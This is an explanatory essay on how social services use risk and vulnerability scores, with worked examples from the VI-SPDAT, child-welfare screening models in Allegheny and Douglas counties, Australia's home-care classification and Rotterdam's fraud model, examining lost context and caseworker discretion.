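# Risk and vulnerability scores in social services: lost context and staff judgement

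## What caseworkers decide and where scores come in

Social services use risk and vulnerability scores when deciding which families to investigate, whom to help first and how much help to give. A vulnerability score, usually summed from a questionnaire, ranks people by how much they need help. A risk score ranks them by how likely some future event is, such as a child's removal from home. Some agencies use a similar tool, a set of fixed rules that sorts people into funding levels. The results go to frontline workers, meaning the caseworkers, call screeners, shelter workers and assessors who deal with clients or their cases and decide or recommend what happens to them.

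Critics say that scores leave out circumstances that should count, and that staff who use them lose the power, skill or time to use their own judgement. Defenders reply that workers without scores treat similar cases differently, and that scarce help should go to the people who need it most. The dispute is hard to follow without some idea of what caseworkers decide.

### Three decisions

In the United States, a child maltreatment case usually begins with a call to a hotline. A teacher, police officer or neighbour describes a concern, and a call screener decides whether to screen the report in or out. A report that is screened in goes to an investigation or, in many states, a milder "alternative response", in which a worker assesses the family and offers services without ruling on whether abuse occurred. If the report is screened out, the child protection agency takes no further action. Screeners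 do this when the caller alleges nothing that counts as abuse or neglect, when there is too little information to act on, or when the matter belongs to another agency.

According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary on the annual federal statistics, agencies received about 4.365 million such reports in the 2024 fiscal year and screened in 47.1 percent of them, down from 57.6 percent in 2017. The total is an estimate because a few states do not supply the number they screen out. *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA), gives a lower figure of 4.09 million. The screener works from the caller's account and any agency records, before an investigator has visited the home. Wrongly screening out a report may leave a child in danger, while wrongly screening one in puts a family through an unnecessary investigation.

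Housing for homeless people poses a different problem because there is too little of it. All Chicago, which runs the city's homelessness database, reports that the local system assesses ten times as many households as it houses. For years, many American providers filled vacancies in order of arrival or picked the applicants they thought most likely to succeed as tenants. HUD, the federal housing department, objected in its *Notice on Prioritizing Persons Experiencing Chronic Homelessness and Other Vulnerable Homeless Persons* (2016) that both practices had failed to reduce long-term homelessness, and that the second shut out the people in greatest need.

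The American and Canadian governments now require communities to use a shared procedure instead, which Americans call coordinated entry and Canadians call coordinated access. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), an ethnographic study of Toronto's system, describes how it works. People come in through common access points, such as a central call centre, rather than applying to one agency after another. A worker gives each person the same standard assessment. The community then ranks everyone assessed and matches the highest-ranked people to whatever housing or support is available. A shared database holds the assessments and each person's history of services, partly so that providers don't have to ask for everything again. HUD's *Coordinated Entry Data and System Performance* calls the four steps access, assessment, prioritization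 and referral.

Communities can largely choose which assessment to use and how to rank people. In the 2016 notice, HUD recommended ranking by length of homelessness and severity of need, and ruled out ranking by diagnosis. It required a standard assessment tool "or process", and accepted matched administrative records as evidence of severe need. The federal rules therefore require a ranking, but a numerical score from a questionnaire is only one way to produce it, although a very common one.

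In home care, the decision is how much help an older person gets. Australia's Support at Home programme pays for help that lets older people stay in their own homes, and it has eight levels of ongoing support. These range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire*. An assessor interviews the older person and records the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool. An official told a Senate inquiry that this can take up to three hours for someone with complex needs, as The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reported. About 113,150 people were waiting for an interview in October 2025, with an average wait of 53.5 days, according to ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system*, an outline for a possible audit by the national audit office.

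### Discretion

Workers in these jobs have traditionally had discretion, meaning the freedom to choose between courses of action within the limits set by rules and managers. The political scientist Michael Lipsky gave the classic account of it in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980). His street-level bureaucrats are the teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who meet the public face to face and have wide latitude over who receives benefits and who receives sanctions. Lipsky argued that the nature of the work means some discretion will always remain in social programmes, even if policy makers want to remove it. The situations are too varied for anyone to write all the rules in advance, and workers have to respond to the particular person. The goals also conflict. A child protection agency has to keep children safe and keep families together, and nobody can write a manual that specifies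 how much of one to trade for the other. Supervisors also cannot sit in on every interview.

Lipsky described street-level bureaucrats as facing more demand than they have time for. They cope by inventing routines: they make people wait, sort them into types, or favour the clients with whom they expect to succeed. Together, these routines become the policy that the public experiences. The American housing providers who picked the most promising tenants are an example.

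For that reason it helps to distinguish discretion from professional judgement, the trained weighing of a particular case. Discretion gives workers room to exercise judgement, but a tired or prejudiced worker may use it badly. Social work scholars have since argued over whether managers have removed discretion from the job. John Harris, reviewing that argument, traces the disagreement to different beliefs about how much control managers want and can secure, and how well workers can resist it. Scholars who think managers have removed discretion can see scores as a new means of control, while those who disagree can see them as a new rule for workers to get around.

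### Kinds of tool

The simplest tool is the summed questionnaire. In homelessness services, the best known is the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool). A worker asks about health, housing history, drug use and similar topics, then adds up the points for certain answers to get the person's vulnerability score. OrgCode, the firm behind the tool, has stopped supporting it, but American communities built much of coordinated entry around it.

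A predictive risk model is a statistical model that is fitted to past records and produces a risk score without requiring an interview with the family. Call screeners in Allegheny County, which covers the Pittsburgh area, have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. It draws on records the county already holds in a central data warehouse. On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the county describes the tool as the first of its kind in child welfare decisions, and the score as an estimate of the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years.

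Australia's home-care tool is a rule-based classification. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* explains that software applies rules set out in section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 to the assessment answers and assigns the person to one of the eight levels. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists that this is not artificial intelligence. Talking points in its *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe the algorithm as built on data from over 22,000 assessments, so the rules came from data as well as legal drafting. The tool differs from a predictive risk model mainly in its output, which is a category of present need rather than a forecast.

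Each design can miss information in a different way. A questionnaire total can reflect only what a client is willing to tell someone they may have just met. A predictive model uses only what agencies recorded in the past, so it has little data on a family that has never used public services. The Australian classification depends heavily on how the assessor turns a long conversation into the answers that the form allows.

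### How a result enters a decision

How much a tool's result matters depends on the agency's rules for using it, not on the kind of tool. These rules take roughly four forms.

An advisory tool gives the worker a score as one more piece of information, which they may follow or set aside. Allegheny County presents its model as advisory. It says staff read the score alongside their own experience and clinical expertise, and that the aim is to "support, not replace" professional judgement.

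In a second arrangement, the result is a default that stands unless the worker makes a case for something else. A decision against the tool's recommendation is called an override. Australia's home-care tool began in roughly this form. HelloCare (2025) reported that guidance from May 2025 let assessors accept the result or adjust it. A tool used this way is still formally advisory, but the default is stronger when it is harder to depart from. Ticking a box takes little effort, while writing a justification and finding a supervisor to sign it may take more time than a busy worker can spare.

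The result can also serve as a gate, so that a person needs a certain score, or a high enough place on a ranked list, to get a service at all. HUD encouraged communities to fill supportive housing only from a single prioritized list, which rules out other routes by which a persuasive caseworker might once have placed a client. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Sorting in Place of Solutions for Homeless Populations*, a first-hand account by Batya Kemper, who had helped social workers at a California public defender's office use the VI-SPDAT, reports that people who do not score high enough are often denied housing and assistance altogether. Workers keep some influence over who qualifies because they administer the assessment. According to earlier interviews cited by Moon and colleagues, workers who disagreed with a client's score sometimes reassessed the client to justify a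 match.

Lastly, the result may be binding, so that the worker may not change it. Home-care classification in Australia has worked like this since November 2025, when a new Aged Care Act took effect. A senior official told the Senate inquiry that an assessment delegate, who formally approves the services, is "not permitted to override the classification generated by the algorithm", according to The Medical Republic. Staff guidance from the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing still allows overrides for some short-term programmes and for residential care, but tells assessors not to use them to move someone between levels of ongoing home support, such as from level 3 to level 4. The department had turned a default into a binding tool within about six months, so how much say a worker has depends on the current rules as well as the software.

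### Why agencies adopted scores

Agencies most readily give scarcity as their reason for using scores. A system that assesses ten households for every one it houses has to turn most people away on some basis. But scarcity alone does not require a score, since a queue or a lottery would ration help just as effectively. The case for scoring also depends on the beliefs that help should go by need and that workers can measure need well enough to compare one stranger with another. HUD stated the first belief openly. Much of the argument over scores is about whether the second is true, which is an empirical question.

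Agencies also wanted workers to treat like cases alike. The Australian department used the phrase "consistent and equitable outcomes" in its talking points. Child protection practice certainly differs widely between places. According to Child Welfare Monitor, 12.0 children per 1,000 in Hawaii were the subject of an investigation or alternative response in 2024, against 90.4 in West Virginia. Much of that gap may come from drug problems, local law and the way states count, so it is poor evidence of how much individual screeners disagree. Several states say that centralised intake, more structured criteria or new screening tools have made their screening more consistent, and Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise* lists consistency among the likely reasons why agencies now screen out more reports than they screen in. This is weak evidence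 that screeners have become more consistent, because Child Welfare Monitor attributes part of the decline in screened-in reports to a political climate that has turned against intervening in families, and a lower screen-in rate does not show that two screeners who heard the same call would now agree about it.

Funders also pushed agencies toward standard assessments. American homelessness organisations that want federal money must enter client data into the shared database and take part in coordinated entry. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice account describes a veteran social worker in tears because imperfect records might lose her the grant that paid her salary. An agency that depends on such grants is hardly free to decide whether to adopt a standard assessment based only on what would best help its clients.

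Scores also help agencies account for their decisions in public. Moon and colleagues note that public agencies have long used data in pursuit of "evidence-based, defensible" decisions. A written ranking is easier to defend to a court, a newspaper or a disappointed applicant than a caseworker's impression, and All Chicago points out that HUD requires communities to make their ranking criteria public. But a ranking helps only if outsiders can follow the reasoning. In October 2026 Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, found that public information did not adequately explain how answers in the home-care assessment led to results, and called the tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

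### Two separate risks

Critics make two claims, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. The first is that agencies oversimplify clients' cases when they reduce them to recorded fields and a score, losing facts that should have changed the decision. Every record leaves things out, so an omission alone is not oversimplification. The second is that workers are disempowered, meaning they lose control over decisions, over what goes into the record, or over the use of their own skill.

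Oversimplification can happen even where staff keep all their authority. Suppose a call screener who is free to ignore risk scores sees a low one. The county's records do not mention the violent new partner who moved in last month. Reassured by the score, the screener does not ask, and screens the report out without knowing about the partner.

A binding classification may also give an older person exactly the level of care that a good assessor would have chosen. The client then loses nothing, but the assessor still has no say. The Ombudsman's report in Australia is mostly evidence of this loss of staff judgement. It found that assessors could not replace a result even when they judged it clinically inappropriate. As EconoTimes noted, the investigation did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct or how often people received a wrong one.

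Lost context and limits on staff judgement are connected in practice, because a worker who knows the client and has the power to act on that knowledge is the usual safeguard against a fact that the form left out. The remedies can still conflict. Adding questions to an assessment may capture more of a client's circumstances, but it also gives the worker more to enter and less time to talk.

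## How a person's circumstances are turned into a score

A fact about a client can be lost at several points between the first question and the final score. These points are easiest to see in the VI-SPDAT, a homelessness questionnaire that a worker can score by hand. The models that Allegheny County and Douglas County, Colorado, have used to screen maltreatment reports need a computer and hundreds of recorded fields. For all these tools, though, people had to decide what to record, what the score should represent, how much weight to give each item and where to set the cut-offs.

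### Answers and points in the VI-SPDAT

Version 2.0 of the VI-SPDAT for single adults, published as OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions' *Vulnerability Index* (2015), usually takes less than seven minutes. The worker first explains that they want only "yes", "no" or one-word answers, and that the person may skip any question. The instructions for version 1, in Community Solutions and OrgCode Consulting's *VI-SPDAT Manual* (2014), are stricter. If someone starts to explain an answer about risky activities, such as exchanging sex for money or sharing needles, the surveyor should politely interrupt. The surveyor needs to know only whether the person does anything of that kind, not which thing or why.

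A surveyor who knows something the client has left out can't add it, because the score is based on what clients report about themselves. The manual's remedy is the full SPDAT, a longer assessment in which trained staff can also use observation, documents and, with the client's consent, information from other professionals. Communities could add local questions to the short survey but could not score them, so a worker might record a fact that had no effect on the total.

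Version 2.0 gives up to 17 points: one for being 60 or older, two for housing history, four for risks, four for "socialization and daily functions" and six for wellness. Some points depend on a single answer, but many cover a group of questions. A person who answers yes to one of the six physical health questions, for instance, gets the same single point as a person who answers yes to all six. For emergency services, the worker adds up the past six months' emergency-room visits, ambulance rides, hospital stays, crisis calls, dealings with police and stays in a cell, and the person gets one point only if the total is four or more. People who score on all three of physical health, mental health and substance use get an extra point.

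A person who refuses to answer a yes-or-no question generally gets no point for it. A woman who doesn't want to tell a stranger about abuse gets the same score on that item as a woman who has never been abused.

The worker then adds up the points and finds the band:

| Total | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | No housing intervention |
| 4–7 | An assessment for rapid re-housing, which is time-limited help with rent and temporary support |
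| 8 or more | An assessment for permanent supportive housing, which has a lasting subsidy and intensive support |

Officially, a total of 8 leads to a further assessment rather than to an apartment. In practice, a number of communities seem to rank people for housing by the VI-SPDAT score itself, according to *Associations Between the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool and Returns to Homelessness* (Petry, Hill and colleagues, 2021). The 2014 manual allowed communities to refer people directly to housing programmes based on this score, but warned that this was less precise. Where communities did so, the short survey was the only assessment a person got.

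### Two people with the same total

Suppose a worker uses version 2.0 to survey two clients, Marcus and Dana. Marcus is 45 and has slept outdoors for six years. He has advanced heart failure and a psychotic illness, and has stopped taking his medication. Dana is 28 and has lived in her car for five months, since her partner left. She has unpaid fines, owes money to her last landlord and avoids doctors when she feels ill.

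| Item | Marcus | Points | Dana | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where they sleep | Outdoors | 1 | In a car | 1 |
| Time homeless | Six years | 1 | Five months, first time | 0 |
| Emergency services, past six months | 26 contacts | 1 | 4 contacts | 1 |
| Legal issues | None | 0 | Unpaid fines | 1 |
| Money | Disability benefit, no debts | 0 | Owes a landlord | 1 |
| Meaningful daily activity | None | 1 | None | 1 |
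| Relationships as a cause of homelessness | No | 0 | Yes | 1 |
| Physical health | Heart failure | 1 | Avoids getting help when ill | 1 |
| Mental health | Could not live alone without help | 1 | No problem reported | 0 |
| Medications | Has stopped taking them | 1 | No problem reported | 0 |
| **Total** | | **7** | | **7** |

Neither scores points on any other item, so both fall in the form's band for a rapid re-housing assessment. Marcus is one point short of the band for permanent supportive housing.

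Some of the differences between Marcus and Dana were lost when they answered the questions. Marcus said yes to the question about chronic problems with the heart or other organs, but he would have said yes with a much milder condition. Other differences were lost when the worker turned the answers into points. Marcus's heart failure and Dana's habit of avoiding doctors fall in the same group of questions, so each is worth one point. His 26 contacts with emergency services and her four both meet the threshold.

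The remaining differences were lost when the points were added up. Marcus had points for years of homelessness, mental illness and missed medication, while Dana had points for fines, debt and a broken relationship. Each set added three points, so anyone who sees only the total can't tell what the points were for. The bands then remove a little more information, since a person with a total of 4 gets the same recommendation as Marcus.

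Community Solutions and OrgCode Consulting acknowledged that someone like Marcus, with a few acute problems rather than many overlapping ones, could score for rapid re-housing and still meet the definition of chronic homelessness. They still advised communities not to let case managers use their discretion to settle borderline cases, because that would undermine consistency. They again recommended the fuller assessment instead, which is reasonable if the community has the staff to do it.

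### Where the points came from

Giving items equal points is a decision about how much each one matters. A person gets one point for having tried to harm themselves in the past year, and one point for having no planned activities that bring them happiness. A different designer might have given the first item five points.

Some of the weights can be traced to an earlier tool. As Petry and colleagues explain, half of the VI-SPDAT descends from the Vulnerability Index, which the non-profit Community Solutions used to identify homeless people at risk of dying early. The index drew on research among homeless patients in Boston. Version 1 of the VI-SPDAT therefore gave one point each for kidney disease, liver disease, HIV and a history of frostbite or similar cold injuries. Heart disease, cancer and diabetes counted only towards an extra point for combined problems. These weights made some sense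 for predicting death, but they became part of a score used to allocate housing.

Version 2 of the VI-SPDAT merged the listed illnesses into the single physical-health point and lowered the threshold for permanent supportive housing from 10 to 8. A person with kidney disease, liver disease and HIV therefore scored two points less for the same illnesses. Someone with none of the listed illnesses lost no points from the merger and had a lower threshold to reach. The designers also removed items that relied on the surveyor's observations, such as signs of poor hygiene or mental illness, so that workers could use the identical survey by phone. OrgCode Consulting and Community Solutions' *Changes in the VI-SPDAT v2.0* (2015) told communities that they did not need to survey people again, since wellness was the only part with a major scoring change.

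According to OrgCode's *Workbook* (2020), earlier changes to the health questions followed concerns about American fair housing rules and about whether people knew their conditions and reported them accurately. Version 3, in OrgCode Consulting's *Vulnerability Index* (2020), includes a question about seven basics, among them food, water, a toilet and a safe place to sleep. A person who lacks any of these gets one point, however many they lack.

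### Records and fields in the child-welfare models

The child-welfare models use county or state records of the children and adults named in a report of suspected maltreatment. When a report arrives, software finds these records and converts them into fields, most of which are counts or yes-or-no values.

Allegheny County's designers built more than 800 candidate fields for the first version of its hotline screening model, which ran until November 2018. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services paper *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) describes how they divided each person's history into periods of 90, 180, 365 and 548 days before the hotline report. An event might therefore count as one of several reports in the past year, with no account of what happened between them.

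For the second version, the team started with 451 fields from child-welfare, jail, juvenile-probation and behavioural-health records, and from birth records, which include the mother's education and whether she smoked before pregnancy. Allegheny County had changed how it classified behavioural-health diagnoses, so the old data no longer matched the new. The team dropped most of the behavioural-health fields and kept only whether a person had ever received these services and how many days had passed since the last one. In those two fields, a father who saw a counsellor after a bereavement can look the same as one who left a psychiatric ward on the same day.

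Douglas County is a wealthy suburb of Denver with far less linked data. Its model used the state's child-welfare records and public-benefit records, but no parental criminal records. Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), in *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, began with 501 predictors and removed 41 related to race. The remaining 460 were of these kinds:

| Kind of predictor | Number | Examples |
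|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | 218 | Programmes, payments, sanctions |
| Child-welfare history | 155 | Earlier reports, allegations and placements |
| Demographics | 51 | Age and gender of each person |
| Current report | 26 | Number of victims, other children, parents and alleged perpetrators |
| Active cases | 10 | Open court and child-welfare cases |

Almost half of the predictors concern public benefits, which shows that the state had the most information about families who received them. Their share of the score may be different, because the model could give many of these fields no weight.

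The 26 fields about the current report cover who is in it and in what role, but not what the caller alleged. If one caller alleged a broken arm and another alleged a dirty kitchen, the score would be the same as long as both named the same people in the same roles on the same day. Trainers told staff that the score did not reflect the current allegations.

Allegheny's first model also left out the allegation. Call screeners already concentrate on the allegation, so the designers wanted the score to supplement it with what screeners might miss, the family's longer history. But Allegheny's designers came to think that leaving out the allegation might have made the tool less credible to screeners, and they added it to the second version in a simplified form. The field for physical maltreatment, for example, is 1 if the child has any allegation in that category, however serious, and 0 otherwise.

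A score can also miss information when people aren't matched to their records. In Douglas County, the matching software compared first name, last name, social security number and date of birth, and linked a person to a record only if all four agreed. If the caller didn't know a stepfather's date of birth, his history could be missing from the score. The researchers recommended extra matching rules, which the county adopted.

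### Choosing the outcome

A predictive model needs a recorded outcome. Agencies care about harm to children, but much of it never enters any database, so the designers needed a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for that harm.

The Allegheny team considered several outcomes to predict. Deaths and near-deaths were the most objective, but there were too few to model because only 21 children in the data had died or nearly died more than 50 days after an earlier report. Confirmed maltreatment was also unsuitable, since most reports in the county fall under a legal category with no meaningful definition of it. The team chose to predict two events within two years. One was removal from home, because the team reasoned that workers remove a child only when they are seriously concerned. The other was a new report about a child whose first report had been screened out.

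The second version of Allegheny County's tool no longer predicted new reports. The county explained that high scores could simply reflect a custody dispute in which relatives kept calling, and that reports were the most racially disproportionate stage of the process. For Douglas County, Vaithianathan and colleagues tested predicting new reports and removals over one and two years, and also chose removal within two years.

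Removal depends on what workers and judges do as well as on what happens to the child. The data therefore include a 0 for a child who suffers at home without intervention and a 1 for a child removed by mistake. The designers knew this and compared their scores with hospital records and serious incidents. Allegheny County's website describes the score as the likelihood of "harm", but the county's Department of Human Services explained in a 2024 research summary that it is the probability that a judge will order the child's removal.

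### Finding the weights with a lasso

The designers of the VI-SPDAT set its points themselves. For the child-welfare models, software calculated the weights from past cases. The second Allegheny model and the Douglas model both use a lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the software searches for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

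−(1/n) Σᵢ [ yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ) ] + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The predicted chance pᵢ comes from the weights:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)))

Each record i is one child in one report, and there are n records. The outcome yᵢ is 1 if the authorities removed the child within two years and 0 if not. The value of field j in record i is xᵢⱼ, such as the number of reports in the past year, and βⱼ is the field's weight. The constant β₀ sets the chance when every field is zero, and the penalty does not apply to it. Σᵢ and Σⱼ are sums over all records and all fields, log is the natural logarithm, and exp is the exponential function.

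The first part of the quantity measures how badly the predictions fit, and confident mistakes add the most to it. For a child whom the authorities did remove, a prediction of 35 percent adds about 1.05, and a prediction of 5 percent adds about 3. The second part adds up all the weights, ignoring plus and minus signs, and multiplies the total by λ (lambda), which sets the strength of the penalty. Software usually puts the fields on a common scale first, so that measuring something in days rather than months makes no difference.

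A field therefore gets a weight of exactly zero unless it improves the fit by enough to offset the penalty. The Douglas team tried values of λ between about 0.00002 and 0.07 and chose 0.000875. At that value, a weight of 0.5 adds about 0.0004 to the penalty, so it has to improve the average fit by at least that much. In Allegheny, 126 of the 451 fields kept a nonzero weight.

The lasso may give a harmful circumstance a weight of zero because another field carries nearly the same information. A large weight is not evidence that a circumstance causes the outcome. The formula also adds up separate contributions, so a dangerous combination, such as a parent who drinks and who drives the child to school, gets no special weight unless the designers create a field for it. The VI-SPDAT has such a field, which adds a point for combined health problems.

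People still had a large influence on the weights. Allegheny's first model used a different regression, and its designers kept fields whose statistical signal passed two successive cut-offs. They described both cut-offs as "rather arbitrary". In Douglas County, Vaithianathan and colleagues chose the lasso because it was easier to run and interpret, although a more complex method, XGBoost, predicted removals somewhat better.

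### From a predicted chance to a rank

Call screeners and caseworkers mostly see a rank rather than a list of weights. The designers sorted the predicted chances from lowest to highest and divided them into 20 equal groups. A score of 20 puts a child in the top 5 percent of children in past reports, and a score of 1 puts a child in the bottom 5 percent. A report that names several children gets the highest score among them, so the number a screener sees may describe only one of four siblings.

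Risk does not rise evenly with the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) report in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* that children in Douglas County with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, while those with the highest possible score, 20, had a 35 percent chance. Scores of 1 and 8 are seven points apart on the scale, but the chances of removal differ by less than five percentage points.

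A rank also depends on the comparison group. The Douglas team set the cut-offs using data from the whole greater Denver area, so families in Douglas County, which is well off, received more low scores than high ones. Cut-offs based on Douglas County alone would have raised many of those scores without changing anyone's predicted chance. In Allegheny's test data, which covered investigated cases, about 55 percent of reports with a score of 20 led to a removal, so a score of 20 does not represent the same risk in both counties.

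Allegheny's managers then added cut-offs for action. Under the 2019 rules, a report that scored above 17 and included a child of 16 or younger was screened in by default, though a supervisor could override this with a written reason. If the score was below 11 and every child was at least 12, the tool recommended screening out. In both cases the screener saw a label such as "High-Risk Protocol" instead of the number. By 2024 the county had widened the low-risk group to scores of 1 to 12 where every child was at least seven. A report about an only child aged nine with a score of 12 would therefore have come with no recommendation in 2019 but been screened out by default in 2024.

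## What it means for a score to oversimplify

People simplify whenever they make a decision. A call screener who hears ten minutes of a neighbour's worries leaves things out, and so does a judge with a 200-page file. Critics of scores therefore have to explain when leaving something out does harm.

Leaving a fact out of a score oversimplifies only if that fact should have changed the decision. Whether it should have depends on the decision's purpose. A client's kidney disease matters if the community wants its housing to prevent deaths, but much less if it wants to house whoever has waited longest. People who disagree about the purpose will therefore disagree about which omissions are oversimplifications.

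The lost information must also still be missing when someone makes the decision. Marcus, the client with heart failure and psychosis, scored one point below the band for permanent supportive housing. If his community then gives him the full SPDAT, and a trained assessor records how ill he is, the short survey has simplified his case without oversimplifying it. If the community instead assigns apartments by survey total, the survey has oversimplified his case. Oversimplification therefore depends on the whole procedure, so the same questionnaire can be harmful in one city but not in another.

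### Four ways to lose a fact

Some facts, often about strengths and relationships, never enter the fields that a score uses. Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis*, studied caseworkers' written notes at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest. They used a topic model, software that finds words which tend to occur together, and gave it starting words for the themes they were looking for. The notes covered children's ties with grandparents and other relatives, and parents' attempts to handle difficult behaviour in new ways. Most predictive models in child welfare rely instead on risk factors in the child and the parents. A hotline screener could probably know less of this than the notes suggest, since most came from a team that gives parenting lessons to families already in the system.

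A score can also easily leave out coercion. The parents in this study could not refuse services they thought unnecessary, and the state had at one time sent every parent to the same services, whatever the family's problem. A mother with no drug problem might have attended a drug and alcohol class because a court told her to. A model with a field for past use of such services would record her the same way as a mother who went because she was addicted. Saxena and colleagues object to Allegheny County's model partly for this reason, although they did not check how often compulsory services had raised a score there.

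A proxy can leave out important context even when every recorded detail is correct. Suppose a single mother spends four months in hospital, no relative can take her son, and the authorities place him in foster care. If a model uses removal as a proxy for harm, his case counts as one it should have flagged, although nobody has harmed him. The data do not distinguish his removal from that of a child who was harmed.

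Adding unlike problems together can also lose facts. Sociologists call this commensuration, which *Commensuration as a Social Process* (Espeland and Stevens, 1998) defines as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. The foreword *What Numbers Do* describes the effect: "Difference is in degrees, not kind." The worker had recorded both Marcus's heart failure and Dana's debt to her landlord, but they are interchangeable in the total.

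Espeland and Stevens also analysed commensuration as a form of power. In a score, whoever sets the point values has the power to decide how much debt equals how much illness, usually without meeting anyone who has either. Defenders of scores can answer that a worker with one apartment to offer has to compare Marcus with Dana somehow, and that published points at least let others see how. That is a good reason to have an explicit rule, but the rule doesn't have to add up points. A community could put everyone with a life-threatening illness first, then rank people within each group by time spent homeless. This rule would still ignore a great deal, but no amount of unpaid fines could move someone ahead of a person with heart failure.

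Finally, a score may give old history more weight than recent changes. In the Midwestern notes, parents lost jobs, found housing, and fell out and made up with relatives, and some problems were gone within a few months. Saxena and colleagues argue that models which treat such risks as fixed give families scores that are too high. They tracked themes in the notes but did not calculate any scores, so they showed that circumstances change, but not how large a model's errors would be.

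Designers can build some of a family's history into a score. Allegheny County's first model counted events over several periods, so a family with no recent reports could score differently from one with three. But reports can stop for many reasons, and the count is zero whether a violent partner has moved out or the family has moved somewhere with less watchful neighbours. Old events can also deserve weight in the score, since a partner who has left may come back.

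### Oversimplification, inaccuracy and bias

Critics often run these three complaints together, and one tool can suffer from all of them, but they call for different repairs.

A score can be inaccurate even when the form includes every relevant fact. If a worker adds up Dana's points and writes 8 instead of 7, the error puts her in the wrong band. A second person checking the arithmetic would fix this, but adding a question about Dana's life to the form would not.

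An accurate score can still oversimplify. Suppose that Douglas County's forecast for children with the highest score, 20, proves exactly right this year. Someone reports that one of those children has a violent father, but he began a long prison sentence last week. The model's data doesn't include parents' criminal records, so the score stays at 20. If the screener relies on the score and sends an investigator to look for a danger that has passed, the agency has ignored a fact that should have counted. The forecast for the group was still right, and this could happen to a family of any background.

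A score can be biased, meaning that it unjustifiably disadvantages one group, even when the record behind it is complete and correct. From 2017 to 2021 the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score about 30,000 welfare recipients for their risk of benefits fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained the model, its code and the data behind it. When the reporters changed only the gender in each person's record, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be scored as high risk. The city had recorded gender correctly, so more detail would not have helped.

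More detail may have made things worse. Rotterdam's model had about 20 variables on language, and people who struggled with Dutch across all of them were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people who spoke it well. In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) trace the model's treatment of migrant mothers to decades-old ideas in Dutch welfare policy about deserving and undeserving recipients, a bias they say the designers inherited along with the categories.

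Lighthouse Reports did not have the results of individual fraud investigations, so it could not tell whether the higher scores were wrong. Groups may differ in how often they break the rules, or investigators may have scrutinized some groups more closely. Even accurate scores could be unfair, since the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards selecting people by language as indirect discrimination.

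Rotterdam's model gave more weight to age than to anything else, and young people got the highest scores. Yet the data used to build it covered 12,707 people, of whom only 52 were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The city knew everyone's age but had data on too few young people to learn anything reliable about them, so it had little basis for the weight that raised their scores.

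### Caseworkers' comments in Rotterdam

Critics also often cite Rotterdam's model for reducing what caseworkers wrote to whether they had written anything, which is true of the comment field. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished investigation by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, describes how the software recorded any comment as 1 and a blank as 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The manual for caseworkers did not mention that their comments fed a fraud score.

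The model did use other judgements by caseworkers, which made up 54 of its 315 variables and included their views of a person's ability to persuade others. In one simulation, a caseworker's doubts about whether a migrant would find work moved him 3,290 places up the list.

Some of the information in the ones and zeros was about the caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports noticed that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude". Those blanks slightly raised the score of a hypothetical migrant worker. A caseworker who found a conversation difficult and wrote nothing could have raised someone's fraud risk score.

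The comment field is a weaker example of oversimplification than it looks, though, because a remark about a person's ambition is very weak evidence of whether they have reported their income. A fraud team arguably should never have had such remarks, and the city might have made worse decisions if the software had understood every word of them.

The outcome the model predicted caused a more serious loss of context. Rotterdam had labelled people "fraud" or "no fraud", and the "fraud" label covered both deliberate cheating and honest mistakes. The city said that many violations arise because recipients must promptly report small changes in their living situation or finances, through a process many of them do not understand. The model did not distinguish a woman who misread a form from a man who hid a second income, though most people would want the city to treat them differently.

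Rotterdam replied that its aim was to find changes quickly and correct payments, so that nobody received too much or too little for long. If that was the aim, intent hardly matters, because the payment needs correcting whether or not the error was deliberate. But investigators went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes in the homes of some of the people it selected, which is hard to explain if the aim was only to correct payments. A Dutch advisory committee also treated the purpose as decisive. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), it accepted risk profiling for welfare re-checks under strict conditions, and said it would allow more variables if the re-checks were less about suspicion and more about offering help.

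### Washington's risk ratings and case notes

Rotterdam's comments show how software can oversimplify what a caseworker writes. A study from Washington State looks at an earlier step, when the caseworker fills in the form. The Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM) was a set of ratings that child-protection workers made during an investigation. More than 30 American states adopted it, and developers have since built its items into more complex algorithms.

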